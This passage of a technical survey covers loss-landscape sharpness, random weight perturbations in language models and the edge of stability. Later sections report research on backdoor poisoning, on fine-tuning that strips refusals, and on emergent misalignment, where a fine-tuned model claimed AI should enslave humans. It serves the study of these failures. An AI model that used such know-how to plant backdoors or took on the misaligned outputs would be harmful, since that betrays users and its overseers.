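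Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this removes Dinh and colleagues' objection for the rescalings that matter in ResNets and, to a close approximation, in vision transformers. However, if a classifier already gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a large number makes it more confident, and both the loss and the adaptive sharpness fall towards zero without any answer changing. Normalising the class scores before measuring the loss prevents this.

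Later work adjusts for scale in other ways. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with the length of the weight vector, because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. This doesn't help in the two-weight network, where both are higher at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The paper claims only that the combination is more robust to rescaling. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses an entropy of the Hessian, which measures how evenly curvature is spread over the eigenvalues rather than how large they are. The paper reports that this measure correlates strongly with generalisation, and that a version of SAM that penalises it outperforms all earlier versions.

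### Do flatter networks generalise better?

Foret and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of 40 measures in which a sharpness-based measure had the highest correlation with generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test with adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. They compared sharpness with test error using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher test error, −1 if it always has the lower, and 0 if there is no relation.

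Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, the flatter ones consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches. All but one of these classifiers had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. Even at 0.04, the sharper of two networks has the higher error in only about 52% of pairs.

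These networks hadn't all reached a very low training loss, and many were transformers, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, kept those with a training error of at most 1%, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of image alterations, flatter networks generalised better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure normalised the class scores. For vision transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

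Networks trained with a higher learning rate, which means larger training steps, were flatter (less sharp). Large steps often help a network that starts from random weights, so flatness and good generalisation go together in that setting. In fine-tuning, large steps can destroy useful features from the original training, which would explain why the flatter CLIP classifiers handled sketches badly. On this account, sharpness reflects how a network was trained and predicts its accuracy only where that way of training helps.

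Andriushchenko and colleagues also use a simple model to show that no single sharpness measure could work for all data. In this model, a suitably scaled version of average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures are 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average measure is 2 and the worst-case measure is 0.5, so the average measure favours the first set and the worst-case measure favours the second. Which set predicts better depends on whether the true answer involves one input or all four.

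SAM's success doesn't show that flatness alone explains generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and proved that flat solutions generalise in some settings. In others, some of the flattest solutions failed on new data, and so did methods that minimise sharpness. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest solutions failed but the same methods still found solutions that generalised, so something other than flatness must have guided training there.

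More recent results are mixed. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that classical sharpness didn't reliably predict generalisation in the language model GPT-2. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, sharper networks tended to have a smaller gap between training and test loss. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that sharpness was never likely to explain generalisation alone. They tested sixteen pairings of sharpness with measures of a network's complexity and found that suitable pairs explain generalisation well in a range of settings. The size of the perturbation used to measure sharpness made a large difference, and some failures remain. Sharpness may still be part of a correct explanation, even though flatter networks don't always generalise better.

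### How far can training remove the sharp directions?

The search reliably finds weight perturbations that raise the loss, whatever its effect on accuracy. A perturbation with 0.5% of the weights' length is enough to sharply raise the loss of an adversarially trained network, and training against such perturbations removed most of the largest curvature in Foret and colleagues' classifier. These findings agree with Sun and colleagues' results that the loss rises steeply in some directions near ordinary solutions, but networks can work without directions that steep.

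Training against harmful weight perturbations has limits. When Wu and colleagues raised γ, the maximum relative size of the perturbation, to 0.02, they got their flattest network and the smallest gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, but both accuracies fell. Sun and colleagues' related method delayed their classifier's collapse but did not prevent it.

Training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) may not protect a network against bit flips, which are much larger than the perturbations used in training. SAM's usual radius on ImageNet is 0.05 for all the weights together, while flipping the top bit of a single 8-bit weight can change that weight by 0.5. SAM may still help if lower curvature near the trained weights goes with lower sensitivity further away, but its objective doesn't guarantee this.

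Researchers have nonetheless tried to adapt the idea. Liu and Chen cite SAR, which applies sharpness-aware minimisation to bit-flip errors. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) proposes using curvature during training for a similar purpose. A fair test would let the attacker search the new weights from scratch. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021) shows why such a test is needed with its results on wider networks, another suggested protection. These networks were somewhat more robust to bit flips, but the paper's attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

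SAM and AWP search for weight changes that raise the training loss, so they don't look for changes that leave it the same. In the classifier with three inputs, the gradient for the weight behind the backdoor is always zero on the training data, so neither SAM's perturbation nor its update changes that weight. The attacker can raise it exactly as before. To prevent this, the inner search would need to use the attacker's loss on inputs that contain the trigger, and the defender would have to guess what the trigger might look like.

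The same limit applies to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a chat model to stop refusing harmful requests follows the gradient of a loss on new data, and the resulting weight change may hardly affect the loss that SAM or AWP flattened. A network's loss can be flat on its original training data and still fall steeply on the new data.

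## How harmless is a random step away from pretrained weights?

The strongest evidence that a random step is harmless comes from *Neural Thickets*, in which Gan and Isola added random noise to every weight of the Qwen2.5 language models and retested them on reasoning problems. More than half of the altered copies of the largest model, which has 32 billion weights, scored at least as well as the original.

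### How often does a random step help?

The noise was Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. Gan and Isola define a model's solution density as the chance that such a step **a** raises its score s by at least some margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(**w** + **a**) ≥ s(**w**) + m ]

With a margin of zero, the density is the share of random steps that don't lower the model's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 0% of 500 random steps met this test in the model with 0.5 billion weights, and 64% did in the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the shares were 8% and 60%. The density also grew with model size when Gan and Isola required a gain of 5%.

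About 60% of the altered copies matched or beat the original, which is better evidence that the model tolerates noise than that noise improves it. If noise changed which questions a model got right but not its overall ability, about half of the copies would match or beat the original by luck. The same noise nearly always harmed the smallest model, so not all networks are this tolerant.

Gan and Isola also scored 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including programming, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. The perturbations that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. They measured this by ranking the perturbations on each task and subtracting the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and 1 if they are unrelated, and it rose with model size. They conclude that a large model is surrounded in weight space by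 specialists, which are better at some tasks and worse at others. Pretraining loss averages over many tasks, so it can be flat where the losses on individual tasks vary.

Chance could also produce this trend. In a small model, a bad perturbation probably harms every task, so perturbations rank similarly across tasks. If the same noise barely affects a large model, most of the remaining differences in score may be due to chance, and those differences would be unrelated from one task to another.

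A much smaller experiment gives clearer support for specialists. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves, then tried 1,000 random perturbations of its weights. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some perturbed copies continued a straight line much better than the original did. After training on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve it. Without any training, noise didn't produce a good continuation. Varied training data may therefore be the reason useful alternatives lie near the trained weights.

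### How long is the step?

Noise with standard deviation σ adds σ² to the squared length of the step for each weight, on average. With d weights, the length is therefore about σ√d, the formula that Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, use to match the step sizes of different searches. For seven billion weights,

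0.005 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 418.

The same noise moves the weights a distance of about 112 in the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion weights, and 894 in the largest, which has 32 billion. The largest model tolerates the noise better even though its weights move eight times as far.

The length of the random step hardly varies between draws. Its standard deviation is about 0.0035, so almost every draw for the seven-billion-weight model is within 0.01 of the mean length.

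A model can survive such a long step because a random step is nearly perpendicular to the steepest direction. The step has length 418, but its component along that direction is typically only about 0.005, no more than the noise on a single weight.

The worst step of the same length could move the full 418 in a single direction, about 84,000 times as far as the random step typically moves in that direction. A model's tolerance of the random step therefore doesn't show how much damage the worst one could do. When Chen and colleagues compared steps of equal length, even the smallest step in the harmful directions reduced every benchmark to its lowest plotted score in all three models.

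Random noise also becomes destructive at sizes not far from the one Gan and Isola used. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along one random direction and measured its coding score:

| Noise per weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Coding was one of this model's more fragile abilities, and the safe region in the 32-billion-weight model was nearly twice as wide. Still, noise of 0.005 can damage at least one ability of a seven-billion-weight model.

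The flat part of such a curve also depends on the measure. When Chen and colleagues used the probabilities the model gives to answers, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, performance changed smoothly with distance. A model can become less confident without changing its final answer. They argue that this doesn't fully explain the flat part, because the altered models often worded their solutions differently and still reached the right answer.

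### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola developed RandOpt, a training method that uses random noise and computes no gradients. They draw 5,000 perturbations, with noise of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 per weight, and score each altered model on 200 training examples. They keep the best 50 models and combine their answers to each new question by vote.

The table compares it with a simple vote among 50 answers from the original model and with two ways of training a single model, GRPO and evolution strategies. GRPO is a common reinforcement-learning method, and evolution strategies use repeated rounds of random noise. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and the USPTO task is to identify the type of a chemical reaction. The figures are percentages.

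| Model and task | Original | Vote alone | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 82.5 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0 | 12.8 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 59.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, USPTO | 27.2 | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 |

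RandOpt does well, but the comparison favours it because it takes a vote among 50 perturbed models, while the models trained with GRPO and evolution strategies each give one answer. On MATH-500, the best single perturbation raises Qwen2.5-1.5B from 43.2% to 48.5%, and the vote raises it to 59.7%, so about two thirds of the improvement comes from using 50 models instead of one.

Some of the gain also comes from answer formatting. In Gan and Isola's analysis of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to GSM8K, the ensemble scored 86.7%. Of that score, 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong, and another 19.0 came from questions it had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under the strict marking, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the marking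 rules.

### The same gain without changing a weight

Dufour and colleagues tested whether the method needs noise in all the weights. They used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which scored 66.6% on Countdown before any change and 90.8% with noise in all the weights, selection and voting. Adding noise to only one block recovered much of this gain. Adding it to any single component of the first block recovered at least 85% of the gain.

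Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and instead added a random number to each of the scores that a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Each voter had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every token it generated and every question. One voter might slightly favour "so" over "therefore" throughout, which could lead it into a different line of reasoning. Selection and voting worked as before.

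| Method, tested on MATH-500 | Perturbations tried | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 63.3 |
| Full-weight noise | 1,000 | 74.7 |
| Full-weight noise | 5,000 | 80.7 |
| Random bias on the output scores | 1,000 | 81.3 |
| Vote among ordinary random samples | none | 77.7 |

With the same budget of 1,000 tries, the output bias beats weight noise by 6.6 points. Weight noise nearly closes the gap with five times as many tries. When both methods used 5,000 tries under the original test conditions, the difference was statistically insignificant in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method was significantly better in three of the other six. On many tasks, then, the output bias gets roughly the same result with fewer tries.

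The last row may be the strongest evidence against the original interpretation. Gan and Isola found that voting alone raised this model's Countdown score only from 64.8% to 66.8%, but Dufour and colleagues reached 92.1% by voting among samples drawn with moderate randomness. Weaker models still needed the selection step. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored at most 34.3% on Countdown with voting alone, compared with 37.4% with weight noise.

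Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a linear approximation, in which a small weight change has its effect by shifting the output scores. At noise of 0.001 per weight, the approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's preferred next token. At 0.004 it reproduced 47.2%, and at 0.006 it reproduced 25.3%. It therefore describes RandOpt's smallest perturbations well but is inaccurate at 0.005, the size Gan and Isola used to measure solution density.

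Dufour and colleagues say their results show that the gains don't require useful structure near pretrained weights, but don't rule out that such structure exists. Their language experiments also stop at seven billion weights, and Gan and Isola found the highest densities in larger models. The reply leaves the evidence for tolerance to noise largely intact, because a vote among fifty models with noise in every weight couldn't have improved the score if the noise had broken most of them.

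### How common are the specialists?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, repeated the search on 18 models. They tried 300 random perturbations at several noise levels, kept the 20 with the best GSM8K scores, and tested those on new questions. Some of the selected perturbations still beat the original weights in 12 of the models, but on average only a fifth kept their advantage.

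They then looked for perturbations that would produce nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, returning the last word of the input or applying a letter cipher. The search succeeded for at least one behaviour in only eight of the 18 models, and three of the behaviours were not found in any model.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that a random step succeeds when it happens to move the model's internal states into the range that produces the target behaviour. To measure that range, they learned a vector that produced the behaviour when added to the model's internal signals, then changed its length and direction until it stopped working. Random search never succeeded in the quarter of cases with the narrowest ranges, but it succeeded in 17% of those with the widest. The correlation was moderate (0.43). GSM8K may therefore be an unusually easy target for random search.

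Selecting the best of many noisy scores also exaggerates improvement. Cendra and colleagues ranked 200 altered copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B by their scores on 200 GSM8K problems. Among the top quarter, those scores rose from about 80% to 88%. The eight-point rise was luck on the selection problems, since accuracy stayed at about 79% on a second set of problems and 68% on the final test.

### Evolution strategies and rounding

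Evolution strategies provide evidence that models tolerate random weight changes, and this evidence doesn't depend on a vote. In each round, the training program draws several noise vectors, adds each one separately to the weights, scores the resulting models, and moves the weights towards the vectors that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models with billions of weights and reports strong results on several benchmarks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model to judge its own knowledge, a task where the reward depends on comparing two separate outputs and ordinary gradient training is awkward.

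Gan and Isola ran the method for 167 rounds with 30 noise vectors per round, so each training run tested about 5,000 altered models. If noise broke most of them, nearly all would score zero and there would be no way to work out which direction to move the weights. The large gains on Countdown therefore show that many altered models still worked. But the noise was only 0.001 per weight, a fifth of the size used in the density measurements, and the scores guide the final change to the weights. That change can do harm. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% to 39.1%.

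It is surprising that 30 vectors are enough, because *Evolution Strategies at Scale* cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the difficulty of exploring weight space grew with the square of the number of weights. One explanation, which Gan and Isola also discuss, is that only a few directions matter much for any one task. If only a few directions matter much for harm too, random noise would seem safe because nearly all of it would fall in directions that hardly matter.

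Rounding is a more familiar undirected change. When engineers convert a model to 8-bit weights, simple rounding moves each weight to the nearest available value, regardless of the effect on the loss. If neighbouring values are 0.004 apart, as in the earlier example, no weight moves by more than 0.002, and the typical error is 0.004/√12, or about 0.0012. Across seven billion weights, these errors combine into a step of length about 97. Liu and Chen's 8-bit Llama-2-7B tolerated rounding errors in billions of weights but not a large error in one.

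### What can random sampling establish?

If 1,000 random steps all leave a model working, the true failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. In general, the bound is 3/n after n steps without a failure, so n steps can detect failures only down to a rate of about 1/n. Liu and Chen's random bit flips made Llama-2-7B fail once in 1,000 trials, which is close to that limit.

Chen and colleagues concluded from 100,000 samples, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged. They give the noise level as 0.01 in one place and as at most 0.003 in another, so it is unclear how far from the pretrained weights this result applies. The result is also only about the share of directions that are safe, and an attacker needs just one unsafe direction.

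More samples wouldn't help much, because random steps almost never line up with a given direction. Even with a thousand harmful directions, noise of 0.005 per weight would typically move the weights only 0.16 within the space those directions span.

Tolerance does rule out some dangers. Nearly every draw moves the weights by roughly σ along any given direction, so a direction in which that small movement alone was ruinous would have shown up in most of the tests. Chen and colleagues make a related idea precise with randomised smoothing, a technique that adds fresh noise to the weights each time the model runs and considers the average score. If that average is p, then after any further weight change of length r it is at least

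Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. This covers even the worst change of that length. With σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and the guaranteed score falls to 50% when r reaches 0.0038. The noise itself has a length of about 251 in a model with seven billion weights. Random steps 251 long therefore support a worst-case guarantee for steps about 0.004 long, and the guarantee applies to the averaged, noisy model instead of the original.

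Random sampling can miss much better models, as Cendra and colleagues found in one experiment. Qwen2.5-3B scored 15.5% on Countdown, and the best of 1,000 random perturbations scored 18.9%, averaged over five runs. They also tried a guided search, which used the scores of earlier perturbations to choose the next one. Although it was limited to 64 random directions and 200 tries, one run found a model that scored 34.5%. None of the random searches had found a model that good, and later guided searches didn't find it again. A search for harmful weights could also use the gradient.

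## Does ordinary training ever move in an adversarial direction?

Training uses the gradient to lower the loss, while an attacker uses it to raise the loss. A training step can still overshoot and raise the loss. Training can also reach harmful weights without overshooting if the loss it lowers isn't the one the model's designers care about.

### Steps that are too long

If the learning rate is η, a gradient descent step is **a** = −η**g**. Putting this into the second-order expansion of the loss gives a change of

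−ηG² + ½η² **g**ᵀH**g**

The first term always lowers the loss, and the second raises it wherever the loss curves upward along the gradient. If the curvature in that direction is λ, the two terms sum to −ηG²(1 − ηλ/2), so the step raises the loss when λ is greater than 2/η.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum in each direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.09, the multiplier in the sharp direction is −0.8, so the weights jump from one side of the minimum to the other but get closer to it with each step. With a learning rate of 0.11, the multiplier is −1.2, so they move farther away with each step.

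If the weights start one unit from the minimum in the sharp direction, the loss starts at 10. After ten steps, all in the direction opposite the gradient, it is about 0.12 with the smaller learning rate and 383 with the larger one.

### Training at the edge of stability

If the loss were a bowl with fixed curvature, an engineer could choose a learning rate below the threshold. In a neural network, though, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set for every update, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This eigenvalue tended to keep rising as long as the steps were short enough to be stable. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

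At a minimum of the loss, an increase of that size in the largest eigenvalue would let an attacker do the same damage with a step about 19 times shorter. Training often moves towards fragile weights, even though that isn't its objective. The increase was smaller in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically drops at the end of training.

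Cohen and colleagues then trained a small network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the threshold 2/η is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The classical theory doesn't predict what happens after that, but in this experiment the loss started falling again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered around 200.

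This regime is called the edge of stability. Cutting the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness immediately rise again until it reached the new threshold of 300. Smaller learning rates can avoid the edge altogether, but one such run took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 at a larger learning rate.

According to *Edge Flow* (2026), training recovers from large swings because they carry the weights into a region of lower curvature, where the swings die down and the sharpness starts to rise again. Its mathematical model of this cycle reproduces the loss spikes well. Researchers understand less about why sharpness rises in the first place. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that the rise has been proved only in simplified models. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that it happens only if the sharpness starts below the level at which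 it would settle and the effective learning rate lets it increase.

Ordinary training does move along an adversarial direction, because the weights swing back and forth along the direction an attacker would choose at a minimum of the loss. But each swing largely undoes the one before, and the loss still falls over the long run.

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and full-batch training. Language models train on small batches of text, with optimisers such as AdamW that scale each weight's step separately, so the simple threshold of 2/η doesn't apply. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, therefore simulated further training on a quadratic approximation of the loss around a checkpoint. In one run, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run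 was evidently close to the edge of stability.

The same pattern appeared in most of the language models tested, which had up to 787 million weights. It disappeared when the batches were too small or when the learning rate became small enough, as usually happens late in training. Every run also had directions of negative curvature. In a quadratic model, the weights diverge along such a direction at any learning rate, but the loss falls along it, so this instability doesn't help an attacker.

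In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still produce a lower loss on new text by the end. They trained models with 22 million and 130 million weights using Muon, an optimiser that replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a nearly orthogonal matrix. They also cite a report of behaviour resembling the edge of stability in models with up to seven billion weights trained with AdamW.

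### Do networks learn in the sharp directions?

The swings have misled researchers about where learning takes place. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that the gradient soon lies mostly in the space spanned by the Hessian's top few eigenvectors, about one for each class in the data, and that this space hardly changes over hundreds of steps. This seemed to show that a classifier with ten classes does most of its learning in about ten directions, the same ones where it is most fragile.

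In 2024, Song and colleagues tested this by removing parts of each update. The training loss stopped falling when they kept only the part in the sharp directions, but the network learned as well as before when they removed that part, even though it made up most of the update.

The bowl with curvatures of 20 and 1 shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the learning rate is at the threshold of 0.1, and the weights are 0.1 from the minimum in the sharp direction and 1 in the shallow direction. The gradient is then (2, 1), so the sharp direction accounts for 80% of its squared length.

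| Step | Sharp position | Shallow position | Loss from sharp direction | Loss from shallow direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.328 |

All the progress comes from the shallow direction. The sharp one takes up most of the gradient and gets nowhere.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also found that updates confined to the sharp directions stop reducing the loss, and that removing those directions after some normal training makes no difference. But networks trained without them from the start often diverged early at larger learning rates. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the sharp part of the update and the rest separately after 4,000 steps. Changing the rest had a marked effect on how fast the network learned, while changing the sharp part had hardly any, though shrinking it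 made training smoother. The sharp part of the update apparently does little except keep the weights near the valley floor, and it does that only when it isn't too large.

Most of an update may lie in the directions an attacker would choose, but the network moves very little along them overall. This weakens the idea that ordinary training is always close to acting like an attack.

### Directions that the data leave alone

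As in the three-input classifier, gradient descent doesn't move the weights in directions that leave the loss unchanged, and it doesn't undo such a move if something else causes it. A weight that never affects the loss on the training data keeps its starting value.

Something similar happens in real networks, which start training from random weights. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measured how a small network's final weights depend on its initial ones. In a large group of directions, a small change to the initial weights remained almost unchanged after training. It had virtually no effect on the network's outputs for ordinary inputs, but it did affect outputs for inputs far from the training data, so the network's behaviour on those inputs depended partly on its random initial weights.

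Training confined to these directions made no progress until it could use about 4,000 of them, but about 300 were enough when they were directions along which training shrinks differences between starting points. This is consistent with the experiments on sharp directions, which removed only the few Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Together, the results suggest that most learning happens in directions curved enough to provide a gradient but not so curved that the weights bounce across them.

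Some common training rules change a weight even when the data provide no gradient for it. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight with no gradient loses 0.01% of its value per step, so about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. Weight decay would therefore slowly weaken a backdoor stored in such a weight. It wouldn't create one, because it moves the weight towards zero regardless of how that affects the network's behaviour.

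Random noise might also move the weights along directions that preserve the loss, but the experiments in *Neural Thickets* and its successors suggest that such noise rarely does much harm. The danger comes from a new example whose gradient has a component along those directions.

### When the loss itself points towards harm

In the two-weight network, the ordinary example has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 2. Suppose the designers also want the input (1, 0) to give 1. With weights (1, 1), the network produces both outputs exactly.

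Someone now adds a false example, which claims that the right answer for (1, 0) is 3. The training loss becomes

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (w₁ − 3)²

while the loss the designers intended is

(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + (w₁ − 1)²

The gradient of the training loss at (1, 1) is (−4, 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights to (1.4, 1).

| Point in training | Weights | Training loss | Intended loss | Loss on the ordinary example |
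|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | (1.4, 1) | 2.72 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| After two steps | (1.64, 0.92) | 2.16 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| End | (3, −1) | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Every step lowers the training loss, but the intended loss ends at 4. The first step raises the intended loss by 0.32, which is not far from the worst possible, since no step of that length could raise it by more than about 0.42.

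The loss on the ordinary example rises a little and then returns to zero. Overall, the weights move by (2, −2), which lies entirely along the direction that preserves this loss. The ordinary example produces no gradient along that direction, so the false example must provide it. Garg and colleagues planted their backdoors in much the same way.

The weight given to the false example hardly affects where training ends. If that example counted for a thousandth as much as the ordinary one, the training loss would still reach its minimum at (3, −1), only more slowly.

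### Data that lead to harmful weights

In 2025, Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 weren't reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

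The two-weight network suggests why an attacker could need only a fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the data. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives little or no gradient against the backdoor. If training uses each document once, 250 poisoned documents push the weights toward the backdoor 250 times, however much clean text comes in between. Real training is more complicated, and the researchers chose an effect that is simple to learn, gibberish output.

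Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can produce harmful behaviour that nobody specified, whereas a poisoner chooses the behaviour in advance. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

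In a control experiment, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a security class, and training on it didn't have this effect. The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment, which depended on pairing a request for help with a harmful answer. A model can fit such examples by becoming slightly better at writing bad code or by becoming generally malicious, and the training loss doesn't reflect which of these the model's designers would prefer.

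Also in 2025, Turner and colleagues produced the effect more cleanly by training models on narrow data such as bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in models with only half a billion weights.

A single rank-one LoRA adapter, which makes a very restricted change to one weight matrix, was also enough to cause misalignment. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains a change to it that is the product of two much smaller matrices. At rank one, the change is **uv**ᵀ, where **u** and **v** are vectors. For an incoming signal **x**, it adds (**v** · **x**)**u** to the output, so the adapter adds the fixed vector **u** in proportion to how strongly **x** matches the pattern **v**.

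If the matrix has 5,000 rows and 14,000 columns, the change alters all 70 million of its weights but takes only 19,000 trained numbers to describe. The change resembles the one-flip backdoor, except that ordinary questions activated it without a special trigger.

These changes can be small. Adam, a standard optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most in each step. A typical fine-tuning run that trains every weight and passes once through 6,000 examples, 32 at a time, takes 188 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, no weight moves by more than about 0.002. In a model with seven billion weights, the whole change has a length of at most about 157, compared with 418 for the random noise that Gan and Isola tested. These are round numbers rather than measurements from either study, but on these figures directed training stays well inside the range that looks safe in random tests.

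Fine-tuning can do harm with honest data too, as it did when Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B.

### Why do attacks on inputs seem more extreme?

Adversarial attacks and ordinary training both use gradients, but they solve different problems. A gradient attack on a photograph can make a network confidently give an absurd answer, while weeks of gradient training on the weights normally produce a working network.

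| | Attack on an input | Attack on the weights | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One image (3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10) | Any or all of the weights | All the weights |
| Aim | Wrong answer on that image | Wrong answers on many inputs | Low loss on the training data |
| Starting point | A real image | A trained network | Random or pretrained weights |
| Typical budget | 8/255 per colour value | 0.001 to 0.01 per weight, or a few bits | No fixed limit on distance |

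One possible explanation is that a weight change has to work on many examples at once, while an attack on an image can be tailored to that image alone. Suppose each of n examples has a gradient of length G with respect to the weights, and these gradients are all perpendicular. Their average then has length G/√n. A step of length e along this average raises the loss on each example by eG/√n, while a step tailored to one example would raise its loss by eG. With 10,000 examples, the shared step raises each example's loss by only a hundredth as much as a tailored step would.

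Attacks on weights work even on large datasets, which suggests that this is not the main obstacle. Sun and colleagues ruined a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a single small weight change, calculated on different images from the ones they tested, so the gradients of different examples must have a good deal in common. Attacks on inputs provide similar evidence, since a single one can work on many examples. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single patterns of small pixel changes that made a classifier err on most photographs they were added to.

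The number of examples limits how bad the result can get, which is why Rakin and colleagues' bit flips reduced accuracy to chance but no lower, though accuracy at chance is still a serious failure.

The other explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that only an attacker is trying to make the network fail. Adam's first step moves each weight by the learning rate, against the sign of its gradient entry. With a learning rate of 0.001, reversing that step gives the formula Sun and colleagues used for their attack. The two steps can use the same examples, network and perturbation budget, and differ only in direction. SAM and AWP take a similar reversed step before every update, and it raises the loss each time.

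Training can also produce failures that the trainer didn't ask for. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it also recommended enslaving humanity. An attack differs from ordinary training in the loss it follows, and a trainer can choose a harmful loss without knowing it.

### Must a learned model withstand optimisation?

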